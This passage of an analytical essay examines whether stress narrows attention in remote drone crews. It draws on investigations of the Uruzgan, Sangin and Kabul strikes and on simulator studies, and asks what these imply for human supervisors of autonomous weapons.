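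Another account comes closer to describing attentional narrowing. A sensor operator and his pilot were sent at short notice to help troops who were under fire from a treeline and had two casualties. The controller on the ground wanted an immediate strike so that helicopters could collect the wounded. The pilot was busy talking to the controller while the sensor operator tracked the target, and the two crew members "hardly talked to each other". The strike stopped the firing, and the helicopters got the wounded out. Afterwards the sensor operator was shaking. He hid in a dark room until his colleagues had left, and then had to pull over on the drive home.

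This crew did its central task well while conversation in the cockpit almost stopped. If one of them had noticed something odd near the trees, the other might never have heard about it. Attentional narrowing could explain their silence, but so could the speed of events. The sensor operator also compared the strike to a training run, and well-drilled people may need few words. Nothing in his account suggests that the crew missed anything.

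Other interviews suggest that crews about to fire do not always lose awareness of everything else. Twenty-two people, more than a third of those Campo asked, described a mission in which they had been told to strike but held back because something about the target or its surroundings "did not feel right". All of them believed they had prevented unintended casualties. If they were right, they were still responding to evidence against the strike while preparing to fire, when many crew members report a surge of adrenaline.

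However, these stories do not show how often crews miss such cues. Many may also come from calmer missions, where it is easier to pause because nobody is under fire. Campo asked about feelings, relationships and attitudes to the work, but not about what crews had noticed or overlooked. Crews could replay recordings to check the details of a strike, but they had to rely on memory for how they had felt.

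### Responsibility and stress caught from others

Campo attributes these reactions to responsibility. He cites Ben Shalit, who reported in his 1988 book *The Psychology of Conflict and Combat* that Israeli officers with war experience were more afraid of letting others down than of dying. Shalit also argued that controllers who direct aircraft from a safe place can feel more stress than they would in the battle, because of the responsibility they carry. Campo does not claim that drone crews feel more stress than the soldiers they support.

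If responsibility causes most of the stress, the intelligence staff who support crews should feel less of it than the crews do. They watch the same live video, usually on screens two to four times as large, but they neither approve the strike nor guide the weapon. One pilot complained to Campo that young intelligence staff in his squadron were so excited about killing that others had to calm them down. But Campo also heard of intelligence staff who had strong negative reactions. He did not count how many reacted each way, so the comparison does not show how much responsibility matters.

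Watching another person under stress can produce a bodily response, and watching on a screen does not seem to prevent it. In 2014, Engert and colleagues put 151 people through a stressful social test while 211 others watched, some through a one-way mirror and some by live video. According to Neuroscience News' *Your Stress Is My Stress*, cortisol rose markedly in 30 per cent of those behind the mirror and 24 per cent of those watching by video. In later experiments with video, the share was as low as 16 per cent. Some observers' cortisol might have risen anyway because the laboratory was unfamiliar, so the share who reacted to the other person's stress may be smaller still.

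Closeness to the person being watched made a bigger difference than watching on a screen. Forty per cent of people who watched their romantic partner responded, compared with 10 per cent of those who watched a stranger. Drone crews and the soldiers they support are somewhere between partners and strangers. They may never have met, but Blair and House point out that they can share a mission, a culture and even friends.

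Cortisol also rises too slowly to affect what a crew notices in the first minutes of a firefight. It might matter later, because missions in support of troops can be long. One of Campo's pilots spent more than four hours over the same patrol, although the two rounds of strikes took only a few minutes.

Other researchers measured cortisol in the panel that watches the speaker in the Trier test. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* reports that these observers' cortisol rose in proportion to the speakers'. But *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* cautions that sitting on the panel may be stressful, so the speakers' stress may not have caused the observers'. In *Securely stressed*, a study of romantic couples, observers' cortisol also tracked their partners', which makes it less likely that panel duty explains everything. Similarly, drone crews' hearts may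 race because guiding a missile is difficult rather than because they fear for the troops.

The study of the Trier panels also predicts that stress caught from another person encourages helping, at least when there is something clear and effective to do. This supports the claim that the crew gives priority to the attacker. A crew that has a missile and can see the gunman has an obvious way to help, so the stress may push it towards firing. The pilot who could not find the sniper had no such way to help.

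Campo's *Distance in War* describes an F-16 pilot with several combat deployments but no drone experience who sat in a Reaper cockpit during a training mission. In the exercise, a small group of friendly troops entered a village and came under fire. The pilot said he could feel his heart rate rising and his adrenaline flowing, much as in his own aircraft, though he presumably knew the danger was not real. This is one person's account, and nobody measured his pulse, but it suggests that the sights and sounds of troops in trouble can cause arousal even in someone who does not believe anyone is about to die.

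### Whether fear for others narrows attention

The evidence for the first steps of the argument is reasonably good. Lojowska and colleagues found that a threat of shock to a partner widened people's pupils and sped up their responses. Campo's interviews suggest that danger to troops matters to crews, and the video experiments suggest that people can become stressed by watching someone under stress on a screen. The last step, from stress to missed cues, is the weak point. A search found no experiment that made people fear for someone else's safety and then measured how well they noticed both central and peripheral cues.

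The US Army came close to such an experiment in the years before 1962, in a project called Task FIGHTER. Mitchell Berkun explained in a presentation that the project's staff wanted to know exactly how performance deteriorates under stress, and why. They analysed the elements of combat and reproduced them as closely as safety allowed. *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962) is mainly about fear of one's own death or injury, but one of the staged emergencies made a soldier believe that he had caused an injury to someone else.

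That situation resembles a remote crew's more than a false dive does, because the imagined harm is to another person. But the soldier would also have had reason to fear blame, so his poor performance could have come from the threat to his own standing. And he believed the harm had already happened, whereas a crew supporting troops is trying to prevent it.

Participants in the experiments by Pennanen and Oksama and by Chu had a milder responsibility, for a partner's bonus, and neither showed narrowing. But the participants also stood to gain from the bonus, and costing a partner a little money is hardly comparable to letting a soldier die.

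If crews do notice less around a target when troops are under fire, they may be narrowing their attention by choice. Finding the gunmen is the most urgent task, and a calm person might also search the treeline first and look for farmers later. Blair and House, writing mainly about the pursuit of individual enemy leaders, present it as an advantage that crews who agree with the purpose of a strike can keep a "laser focus" for hours. An observer could not easily tell such deliberate concentration from the involuntary kind in the 1959 hypothesis, because both would leave the farmers unnoticed.

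An experiment could separate attentional narrowing from a deliberate choice to put friendly forces first. Participants would search simulated drone video for gunmen while a bystander sometimes walked into the picture and a message raising a doubt sometimes appeared in the chat window. Half would believe that a partner in the next room would get an electric shock if they were slow to find the gunmen. Everyone would have the same time and hear the same recording of soldiers under fire, so neither haste nor noise could explain a difference between the groups. They would all earn as much for reporting a bystander or a doubt as for finding a gunman, so they would have no financial reason to neglect either. Narrowing would be the most likely explanation if the people who feared for their partner found the gunmen as well as the others did but missed more bystanders and doubts. To check whether they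 were still choosing to put their partner first, the researchers could make the shock depend just as much on missed bystanders and doubts. If the extra misses then disappeared, the participants had probably been setting priorities.

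## Cues missed in three drone operations

After some mistaken strikes, investigators have traced a cue from the screen where it first appeared to the person who could have acted on it. Three American operations in Afghanistan are useful cases because the people watching by drone were trying to protect troops, so they had a reason for stress even when they were safe themselves. Each operation had a cue that might have stopped the attack. Narrowing could explain why someone failed to notice such a cue, but not why they argued it away or never received it.

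### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, helicopters took a 12-man American special forces team and 50 Afghan police and soldiers to the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. On the radio they heard Taliban fighters calling for reinforcements. At 04:54 the crew of a gunship spotted vehicles five or six kilometres from the nearest troops. A Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada began watching the vehicles too, and followed them alone when the gunship ran low on fuel 40 minutes later.

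The vehicles, eventually three, were carrying more than 30 civilians. The Predator crew tracked the vehicles for about three and a half hours. Two American helicopters then attacked, killing up to 23 people and wounding 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

The military recorded what the crew said, and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the transcript in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, two parts of one essay, combine the crew's conversations with interviews by Major General Timothy McHale's team for the official investigation.

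The first important cue was the presence of children. Analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, known as screeners, watched the Predator's video and typed what they saw into a chat window. They reported at least one child near a vehicle at 05:36 and two at 05:38. The sensor operator said he doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to report children but not rifles. He told the air controller with the troops about the children, but called them "possible children". Three minutes later, without consulting the screeners, he added that the crew had seen the potential use of human shields.

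At about 07:30 the controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The sensor operator thought they were about 12, and the pilot said early teens. The screeners then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The crew had therefore received the cue, discussed it and passed on a weaker version, which is not attentional narrowing. They may have missed the children earlier, since both the sensor operator and the mission intelligence coordinator, who handled the chat, said they had not seen them. Poor video doesn't fully explain this, because the crew in Nevada had a better picture than the screeners in Florida. The crew had been searching for rifles, which made a child a peripheral cue, whereas the screeners' main task was to describe who was there. There were also several screeners, who could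 review the video. So the crew might have missed the children even without stress, and that no longer mattered once the message arrived.

The second cue was the convoy's direction. Shortly before 07:00, two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At about 07:10 the lead screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were "too far away from blue forces [friendly troops] to be flanking". The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell and that the jets had probably scared them. He later suggested to the crew that the people in the vehicles might have called off an attack, but did not say that the screeners thought the convoy was leaving. Nobody passed the screeners' judgement to the controller.

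The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a flanking force was the most conservative choice, because it kept the troops safe. One investigator was surprised, since to him "conservative" meant not firing. A crew that reasoned like the pilot could notice every cue and still report an attack on weak evidence. If it judges that mistaking an attack for a retreat is three times as bad as the reverse, it should report an attack whenever it thinks the chance of one is above 25 per cent.

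#### What the camera showed

Some cues were barely visible. The crew's safety observer compared the view to looking through a "soda-straw". The sensor operator kept the camera on the leading pickup, which had only male passengers, so the other two vehicles carrying the women and children were mostly out of frame.

The women got out when the convoy stopped for dawn prayers at 06:17. The sensor operator scanned the group, but nobody in Nevada or Florida identified a woman, and at about 07:30 the screeners still counted 21 men and no women. Because the screeners missed them too, the blurred infrared picture is a better explanation than stress in the Predator crew. Infrared also does not show colour, and the helicopter crews, who were closer, stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian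 deaths*.

#### Belief and eagerness

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret new evidence to fit it. A biased person may notice many details but interpret them as support. Attentional narrowing should instead make a person miss peripheral cues, whether or not they support the belief.

The Predator crew noticed many details. They took cold patches on men's chests as a sign of hidden weapons and the dawn prayer as a sign of the Taliban. When passengers got out without rifles, the crew decided the rifles were probably still in the vehicles. McHale's team found that observers had positively identified only three weapons during the pursuit.

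This comparison isn't perfect, because any hint of a threat is a central cue for a crew looking for proof of one. But the crew also noticed details that had little to do with the decision. Over more than two hours, they repeatedly discussed whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford, and even the slots in its grille. If their attention had narrowed, they should have stopped noticing details like these first. Their attention therefore seems to have been fairly broad for much of the pursuit, though it could still have narrowed in the last few minutes.

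The crew also wanted to attack. The pilot said he had been hoping to make out a rifle, and the sensor operator called the convoy a "sweet" target. One of the analysts in Florida complained that the crew's desire to strike was interfering with their judgement. Eagerness is a form of arousal and might narrow attention, but here its effect is easier to see in how the crew interpreted what they had noticed.

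Article 36 (2022), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues instead that military personnel looked at the scene only for what would make an attack lawful. Some of the radio traffic supports this. At 05:03, before anyone had established who was in the vehicles, the controller said that the rules of engagement probably covered a strike. At 05:26 he said that he was trying to work on a justification. This is also a restricted search for information, but it would result from how the controller understood his task and could happen to someone entirely calm.

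#### The view from headquarters

The clearest case of an unnoticed cue in Uruzgan involved Colonel Gus Benton, a special forces commander at Bagram Air Field who was not part of the drone crew. He arrived in his operations centre that morning believing troops were already in a fight. When he saw the vehicles on the video, he concluded they were approaching Khod. A marker in the corner of the picture showed they were heading south-west, but he told investigators he had missed it. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the village when first seen and about 15 kilometres away by the time of the attack.

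Benton's mistake resembles narrowing, but he had just arrived, had not looked at a map and had assumed the vehicles had got closer while he was on his way. Expectation and haste could explain the mistake equally well. The mistake also didn't cause the attack. Benton telephoned Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit at Kandahar to press for a strike, but a lawyer there advised Petit that the grounds were insufficient, and Petit's staff decided to have helicopters stop and search the vehicles.

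The ground commander in Khod did not know about that decision. To reach him, headquarters had to send a chat message to the Predator crew, the pilot had to relay it by radio, and the commander had to switch on a satellite phone. He had no video or access to the chat, and he cleared the attack believing the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. One of the helicopter pilots estimated that it would take about three hours.

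In its summary of the investigation, U.S. Forces Afghanistan said drone personnel "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. In most of the failures whose details are known, personnel appear to have noticed the cue, so "downplayed" fits better than "ignored". In a statement on the findings, the US Air Force (2010) listed problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making.

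### Sangin, April 2011

Events moved much faster at Sangin. On the morning of 6 April 2011, Taliban fighters ambushed American Marines patrolling a road in Helmand province. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes the sequence of events, drawing on a 381-page military investigation and interviews.

The Marines first reported gunfire at 08:20, and a Predator was overhead seven minutes later. Officers at a base 12 miles (19 km) away asked its crew, in Nevada, to search for insurgents west of the road. The platoon's lieutenant wrongly told the officers that all his men were within 50 yards of the road. Some were more than 200 yards west of it, shooting at buildings further west.

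At 08:41 the pilot reported flashes of gunfire from three figures lying in a poppy field. Thirty-one seconds later, the officers ordered him to prepare to fire if someone could confirm that the figures were hostile. They authorised the strike at 08:49. The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic.

The missing cue was the direction of the shots. An air force analyst in Indiana, watching the same video, typed that three friendly people were in view and shooting west. He then withdrew "friendly" and wrote that he could not tell who they were, but he remained certain that they were firing away from the Marines on the road. His messages went to a mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California, who thought the shots were going east, towards the road. The trainee asked the analyst to check again and did not tell the drone crew. The analyst could not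 hear the radio traffic, so he did not know a strike was imminent.

The analyst's doubt never reached the pilot, so the pilot's failure to act on it is not evidence of narrowed attention. The people in California argued about it, so they had not overlooked it either. Procedures and training also discouraged such warnings. The battalion directing the strike had recently changed its procedures to prevent the "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts. Analysts said they were trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or a possible war crime. Colonel Randy Newman, who led the investigation, concluded that the analysts should have been more forceful.

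The video also gave the pilot this information. When he watched the recording afterwards, he saw the shots going away from the road and was baffled that he "saw exactly the opposite" at the time. This evidence is unusually valuable because stressed operators rarely get to compare their live impression with a second look.

Missing the flash's direction could be evidence of narrowing. The pilot was looking for people who were shooting, and a flash was enough to find them. Its direction was a secondary cue, like the word in the Stroop task. A person using fewer cues might notice the flash but miss its direction.

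However, the pilot remembered the wrong direction rather than being unsure of it. He had reason to expect that direction because he had been told to look for insurgents west of the road. The coordinator and trainee made the same mistake. Expectation acting on a small, blurred picture explains all three errors. Narrowing might have contributed by causing them to miss the direction, leaving expectation to fill the gap, but it would not have produced the wrong answer by itself.

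The analyst's reading was correct, but calm may not explain it. He knew less about the coming strike than the crew did, so he may have been calmer, but he may also have been less committed to the idea that the men were insurgents. His job was also to help prevent mistakes, which made contrary evidence more central to it. The pilot was calmer when he watched the recording, but he also already knew the answer.

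Neither fatigue nor eagerness explains the pilot's mistake well. He had taken his seat only minutes before the call for help, although he could have been tired already. When he first saw the figures, he warned that they might be animals and told his crew to wait.

A shortage of time is a more plausible explanation. The coordinator said they had run out of time, and a sergeant in the platoon said the Marines had too little time to assess the situation. But the order to fire came eight minutes after the pilot reported the flashes, and relaying a doubt about their direction would have taken seconds. The lieutenant later said the insurgents' fire had mostly died down before the strike, so the Marines may have had more time than the people helping them believed.

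### Kabul, August 2021

In Kabul, a child was visible on military video before the strike team launched the missile, but nobody on the team noticed. Of the three cases, this one provides the strongest evidence of attentional narrowing, though that evidence is still weak.

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Over the next few days, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. In a briefing transcribed by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Frank McKenzie, gave the sequence of events. At 08:52 on 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the military associated with ISIS-K. American personnel followed the car by drone for about eight hours. At 16:51 the driver pulled into a courtyard, and at 16:53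 a missile from a Reaper drone hit the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation. Analysts decided that a package was explosive because the men handled it carefully, and they interpreted the driver's erratic route as an attempt to avoid surveillance. One official took a man closing the courtyard gate and someone running inside as signs of a plot.

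The air force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, carried out a second investigation and attributed the strike partly to confirmation bias. He explained in The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* that once people think someone is suspicious, they start to see everything he does in that light. Ahmadi's computer bag, for instance, looked like one used to carry explosives in the airport attack. The belief had some basis, because the next day someone fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the compound where the surveillance had begun, but that car was not Ahmadi's.

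Narrowing is a poor explanation for the mistake about Ahmadi, because analysts noticed his bags, water containers, passengers and route over eight hours but misinterpreted them. The missed child is a separate problem, because the view of the courtyard mattered only in the last two minutes. McKenzie said both that the strike was not rushed and that his forces were under "extreme time pressure". These statements are easier to reconcile if the first is about identifying the car and the second is about checking who was near it.

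#### The child on the video

Said found evidence of a child on the video from two minutes before the launch. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* reports that nobody had seen the child in real time. The strike team followed the car, the central cue, and hit it accurately but missed the child, a peripheral cue, as attentional narrowing predicts.

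But the child was also very hard to see. *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) quotes Said telling reporters, "You have to be looking for it," and he had had weeks to study the recordings. A calm person with two minutes might have missed the child as well. Researchers could test this by showing those two minutes, at normal speed, to analysts who had never heard of the strike. If most of them also missed the child, there would be no need to assume that stress played a part.

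The team's beliefs may also have affected where it looked. McKenzie said that the team was convinced the area was clear of civilians, and people who think they are watching terrorists prepare a bomb have less reason to look for children. Stress could have made this worse, since in one of Hockey's experiments people working in noise missed more of the lights that seldom came on. But confirmation bias can stop people from looking for an unlikely cue even without stress.

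A CIA drone was also following the car, and its operators saw children, possibly inside it, moments before the missile hit. The pages that Khan obtained do not mention this, though they recommend better coordination. If nobody told the strike team, this was a failure of communication and is not evidence about the team's attention. Another cue was new intelligence that the attack on the airport had been delayed until the next day. According to one person interviewed by investigators, it arrived before the strike, but military personnel were worried about losing the target. They seem to have known about the delay and decided that it did not justify waiting.

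Said asked reporters to consider how much stress the force was under, and Stars and Stripes (2021) lists the heightened threat among the causes of the strike. These are reasonable descriptions of the setting, but they don't show how stressed any particular analyst was or how stress affected that person's attention. Fatigue is also possible, because the pursuit lasted eight hours, but the published findings don't give anyone's shift length.

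The case is also an imperfect example of remote work. Lambert reports that the commander who decided on the strike was in Kabul and so had reason to fear for their own life.

Said's recommendations mainly addressed bias and communication. He proposed adding someone to the strike team to argue against its conclusions, sharing information better during an operation, and reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike. The review could also reduce losses from attentional narrowing if it made looking for civilians somebody's main task.

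### What investigations can establish

The recordings are the strongest evidence in all three cases. Chat logs can show to the minute when someone reported a child, and cockpit audio can show whether the pilot passed the report on. Recordings are less reliable evidence of what people noticed, because a crew member can see something and not mention it. Even the logs can be disputed. The intelligence sergeant who read the Uruzgan chat messages to investigators later said that every report of children before the attack had been of "possible" children, but the word "possible" was not in the messages he had read out.

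Testimony is weaker evidence still. The gunship's commander told McHale's team that, without one piece of information whose nature is redacted, he would not have considered the vehicles a threat, but on the radio he had pressed for permission to fire. The Predator pilot first recalled about 200 sightings of long objects that might have been weapons, then about 30 weapons, and finally one or two definite reports from the screeners. Witnesses may have misremembered, but they also had reason to protect themselves. Four officers received formal reprimands after Uruzgan, and a reprimand usually ends an officer's career.

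Nobody measured arousal in any of these operations, but a few people described their feelings afterwards. The Uruzgan pilot said he felt he was in the situation with the soldiers on the ground. Petit admitted to "near panic" after Benton's call, but he relaxed when he heard how far the convoy was from the troops, and then took his lawyer's advice. His account shows that a senior officer away from the fighting can feel acute stress and still use new information soon afterwards, but it does not show whether he missed anything in between.

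The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators usually examine a strike only after it has gone wrong. Suppose crews carry out 900 strikes under severe stress and 100 calmly, and miss an important cue in 5 per cent of each kind. There would be 45 failures under stress and 5 without it. Someone who read only the investigations would find that 90 per cent of the failures happened under severe stress, even though stress had made no difference to the failure rate.

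To estimate the effect of stress, researchers would also need data on the strikes that went well and those that crews called off. The crew members who told Campo they had held back from a strike may have noticed the kind of cue that others missed in Uruzgan and Kabul, but because nobody died, there was probably no investigation to record how they noticed it.

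## What carries over to supervisors of autonomous weapons

In a simulator, researchers can run the same mission with and without stress and count the cues that people notice as well as those they miss, a comparison that investigations lack. A search found no such experiment on people supervising autonomous weapons, but several groups have studied students in charge of simulated drones. How well these results and the evidence from drone crews apply to supervisors depends on how similar the jobs are.

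### How the two jobs differ

A drone crew has at least two people for one aircraft, while a single supervisor may oversee several autonomous weapons. If a demanding task encourages narrowing, as Bursill's experiment with heat suggests, supervisors should be more prone to it than drone crews. Even a calm supervisor should miss more, because he has less time to watch each weapon.

Supervisors will probably also have less time for each decision, which makes missed cues more likely even without stress. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran. The average of one attack every 86 seconds gives an idea of how quickly people may have to check what software proposes. Claude is not a weapon, though, and the average does not show how long anyone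 spent on a target, since many teams could have worked at once.

Distance from the people involved, by contrast, should reduce narrowing, because a supervisor who sees symbols on a map has less reason to feel the fear for others that crews describe. But he also has fewer cues. Unlike a crew that has watched a house for a week, he may not know that children play in the yard. Supervisors could therefore narrow less than crews and still make more mistakes. NOTUS reports that American forces in the war in Iran mistakenly struck a girls' school listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Even a calm supervisor would miss such an error unless he could check the age of the data.

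A supervisor's behavior is harder to predict when software chooses the target. The Uruzgan crew spent hours building a case against the convoy. A supervisor has invested nothing in the software's proposal and might drop it more easily. But he might also assume that the software has already checked whatever he cannot see. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly, and it does not require stress. The supervisor's instructions also matter. Doubts about the target are peripheral cues when his job is to release weapons quickly, and giving him the job of looking for reasons to stop makes them central.

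Both jobs include long quiet spells. A crew still has an aircraft to fly and a camera to point during them, but a supervisor may have nothing to do until a proposal arrives. Low arousal should make narrowing less likely during these spells, though the supervisor may stop paying attention altogether.

Blame could increase the supervisor's stress. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. A supervisor may therefore have to answer for a software error that he failed to catch. This adds to the threat to his standing, although experiments with audiences and cameras give only mixed evidence that such a threat narrows attention. If he feels that the software made the decision, he may be less stressed but also less careful.

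### What the rules require

According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Pentagon distinguishes between semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons roughly match what academics call "human in the loop", where a weapon needs a person's decision before it attacks a target. Operator-supervised weapons are closest to "human on the loop", where a weapon can attack unless a person stops it.

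A supervisor who has stopped paying attention will delay the attack if the weapon needs his approval, but will let it go ahead if the weapon attacks unless he stops it. A supervisor whose attention has narrowed to the proposed target could let a mistaken attack happen under either arrangement.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a department summary, operators must also take appropriate care, and the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions. This wording may have changed, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026.

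The Senate Armed Services Committee included the requirement in its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

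"Appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify how many weapons one person may supervise or how long that person must have to decide. A supervisor with the authority to stop an attack could formally satisfy the rule and still miss the reason to stop it. The requirement for realistic testing could be more useful if the tests include supervisors under stress and count the cues they miss.

### Criticism and overload in a simulator

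*Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest experiment to such a test. Sixty-eight students at the University of Central Florida each directed several simulated drones. They assigned the drones to targets on a map and plotted routes around hazard zones. When a drone reached its target, they searched its camera picture for an object such as a yellow car. The drones carried no weapons, but the work was closer to supervising than to flying.

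In the control trials, students had two drones, with 14 targets and nine hazard zones on the map, and each target expired after 60 seconds. One of the stressful trials kept these settings but added a message every 30 seconds. About two-thirds of the messages were critical, such as "You are not meeting expectations", and the rest were neutral. The messages were scripted and did not depend on how well the student was doing. In the other stressful trial, students had six drones, 18 targets and 14 hazard zones, and targets expired after 45 seconds. Every student did both stressful trials, each after its own control trial. Half the students did the trial with messages first, and the other half did it second.

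Both kinds of stress increased the students' distress, heavy demand more than criticism. Neither changed their average heart rate. Their performance was as follows.

| Average | Control | Criticism | Control | Heavy demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of assigned targets engaged | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Share of searches that found the object | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

These results are not yet evidence of attentional narrowing, because both performance measures concern the main task. The simulator did include a suitable peripheral cue, hazard zones that damaged drones, but the researchers did not use damage as a performance measure. If stressed students had engaged as many targets as before but flown into more hazard zones, that would have looked like narrowing.

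The control trials also lasted 5 minutes and the stressful ones 10, which can affect the scores. Suppose a student assigns a new target every 30 seconds, and two drones are still on their way when the trial ends. After 5 minutes the student has engaged 8 of 10 targets, or 0.80. After 10 minutes the student has engaged 18 of 20, or 0.90. A similar effect could explain why students seemed to engage a larger share of targets under criticism. A longer trial also gives students more time to improve or get tired.

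The two control conditions had identical settings and lengths, yet their scores differed as much as those for criticism and its own control, which casts further doubt on the effect of criticism. Students scored exactly the same under criticism as in the control condition for heavy demand. The difference between the controls may partly be an after-effect of heavy demand, because half the students went straight from it to the control trial for criticism.

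Heavy demand had a clearer effect, reducing the share of targets engaged by 0.20. But the numbers of drones, targets and hazards and the expiry time all changed together, so it is unclear which mattered. A target that expires sooner is harder to reach, however attentive the student is. The total number of targets engaged may even have risen. If students with six drones assigned three times as many targets per minute as those with two, a share of 0.57 would mean they engaged more than twice as many.

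The criticised students may have been giving up a little, which is a different problem from narrowing. Criticism made them less engaged with the task but did not reliably increase their worry. Blood also flowed more slowly through arteries supplying the brain, which often happens when people lose sustained attention.

Another difference is that participants' heart rates did not change, whereas drone crews describe pounding hearts during a strike. If narrowing depends on that kind of arousal, it was unlikely to appear in this experiment. An average over several minutes could also hide brief peaks, as Matthews and colleagues acknowledge when discussing their stress measures. The result also means that, for people monitoring supervisors, a steady pulse does not rule out distress.

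One finding more closely resembles the neglect of a secondary task. In the trial with criticism, students who tended to worry about their own worrying added fewer points to their drones' routes the more worried they were, which suggests that they took less trouble to avoid hazards. The other students added more points the more worried they were. This pattern appeared in only one of three performance measures, and the researchers had no record of what the students looked at, so they could not tell whether the worried students had overlooked the hazards or made less effort.

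### Choosing people who cope with stress

An air force that selects calm supervisors by testing them in a busy simulator could pick people who do badly when they expect blame. Matthews and colleagues found that students' reactions to criticism barely predicted their reactions to heavy demand, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.18 for distress, worry and engagement. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about persistence coped better with heavy demand but not with criticism.

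Panganiban and Matthews (2014), in *Executive Functioning Protects Against Stress In Uav Simulation*, examined executive functioning, which includes the executive control that Booth studied. Participants ran a drone simulation under a high workload while facing evaluation. Their executive functioning was more strongly related to how stressed they felt than to how well they performed. People who were good at holding back responses seemed less likely to feel worried, distressed or threatened, though the researchers say the finding needs to be replicated. Supervisors chosen for this ability might feel less distress without being much better at noticing a mistaken target.

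### Checking software under a time limit

Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, tested a task closer to approving a proposed target. Twenty-four students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University checked pictures from a simulated drone after software had drawn red boxes around possible targets. They could accept, correct or reject the boxes. If they did nothing before time ran out, the software's choice stood, as it would with a weapon that attacks unless a supervisor objects.

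The students had a time limit of either 5 or 10 seconds, and the software was right either 40 or 80 per cent of the time. Each student did all four combinations, in runs of about seven minutes. They were significantly more accurate with the shorter limit. Accuracy was 78 per cent when they had 10 seconds and the software was right 80 per cent of the time, and 85 or 86 per cent in the other three conditions.

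Liu and colleagues suggest the students lost interest because 10 seconds was too long. But they also point out that the simulator may have moved on when time ran out instead of counting a missing answer as an error, which could have inflated the scores under the 5-second limit. Neither limit was very tight. Students took less than 3 seconds per picture on average, and they rated their workload at about 38 out of 100 with the shorter limit and 34 with the longer one.

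The 78 per cent is also troubling because, if the accuracy scores are comparable with the software's reliability, students would have done about as well by accepting every proposal. With software that was right only 40 per cent of the time, they corrected most of its errors. The difference could be a sign of automation bias, but the evidence is weak because the effect of reliability on accuracy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.069). The students did not know how reliable the software was and had only a few minutes to judge.

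Unlike Matthews and colleagues, Liu's group scored secondary tasks. Students had to respond to intruding aircraft, suggested route changes and a small status light at the top of the screen. The light is the closest to a peripheral cue, because people were unlikely to notice it change unless they looked at it. The shorter limit had no reliable overall effect on how quickly students responded to any of the three.

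That counts slightly against the idea that a deadline makes people neglect secondary cues. But the researchers measured how quickly students responded, not how often they missed an event. Intruding aircraft appeared only two or three times in each run, so a few slow responses could have hidden a real effect or created a false one. Nobody was under much pressure either, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a supervisor would notice with an attack seconds away.

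### Missing cues through boredom

A supervisor can also miss cues because too little is happening. People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It often appears within the first half-hour.

In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) put 30 people in charge of a simulated network of unmanned vehicles for four hours. They worked in groups of three in a mock control room, where they could talk, eat, read and use their phones. Software planned the vehicles' routes and tracked known targets, while the participants identified new targets, approved attacks on hostile ones and answered messages from a command centre. These tasks are close to a remote supervisor's job, except that they had no real consequences.

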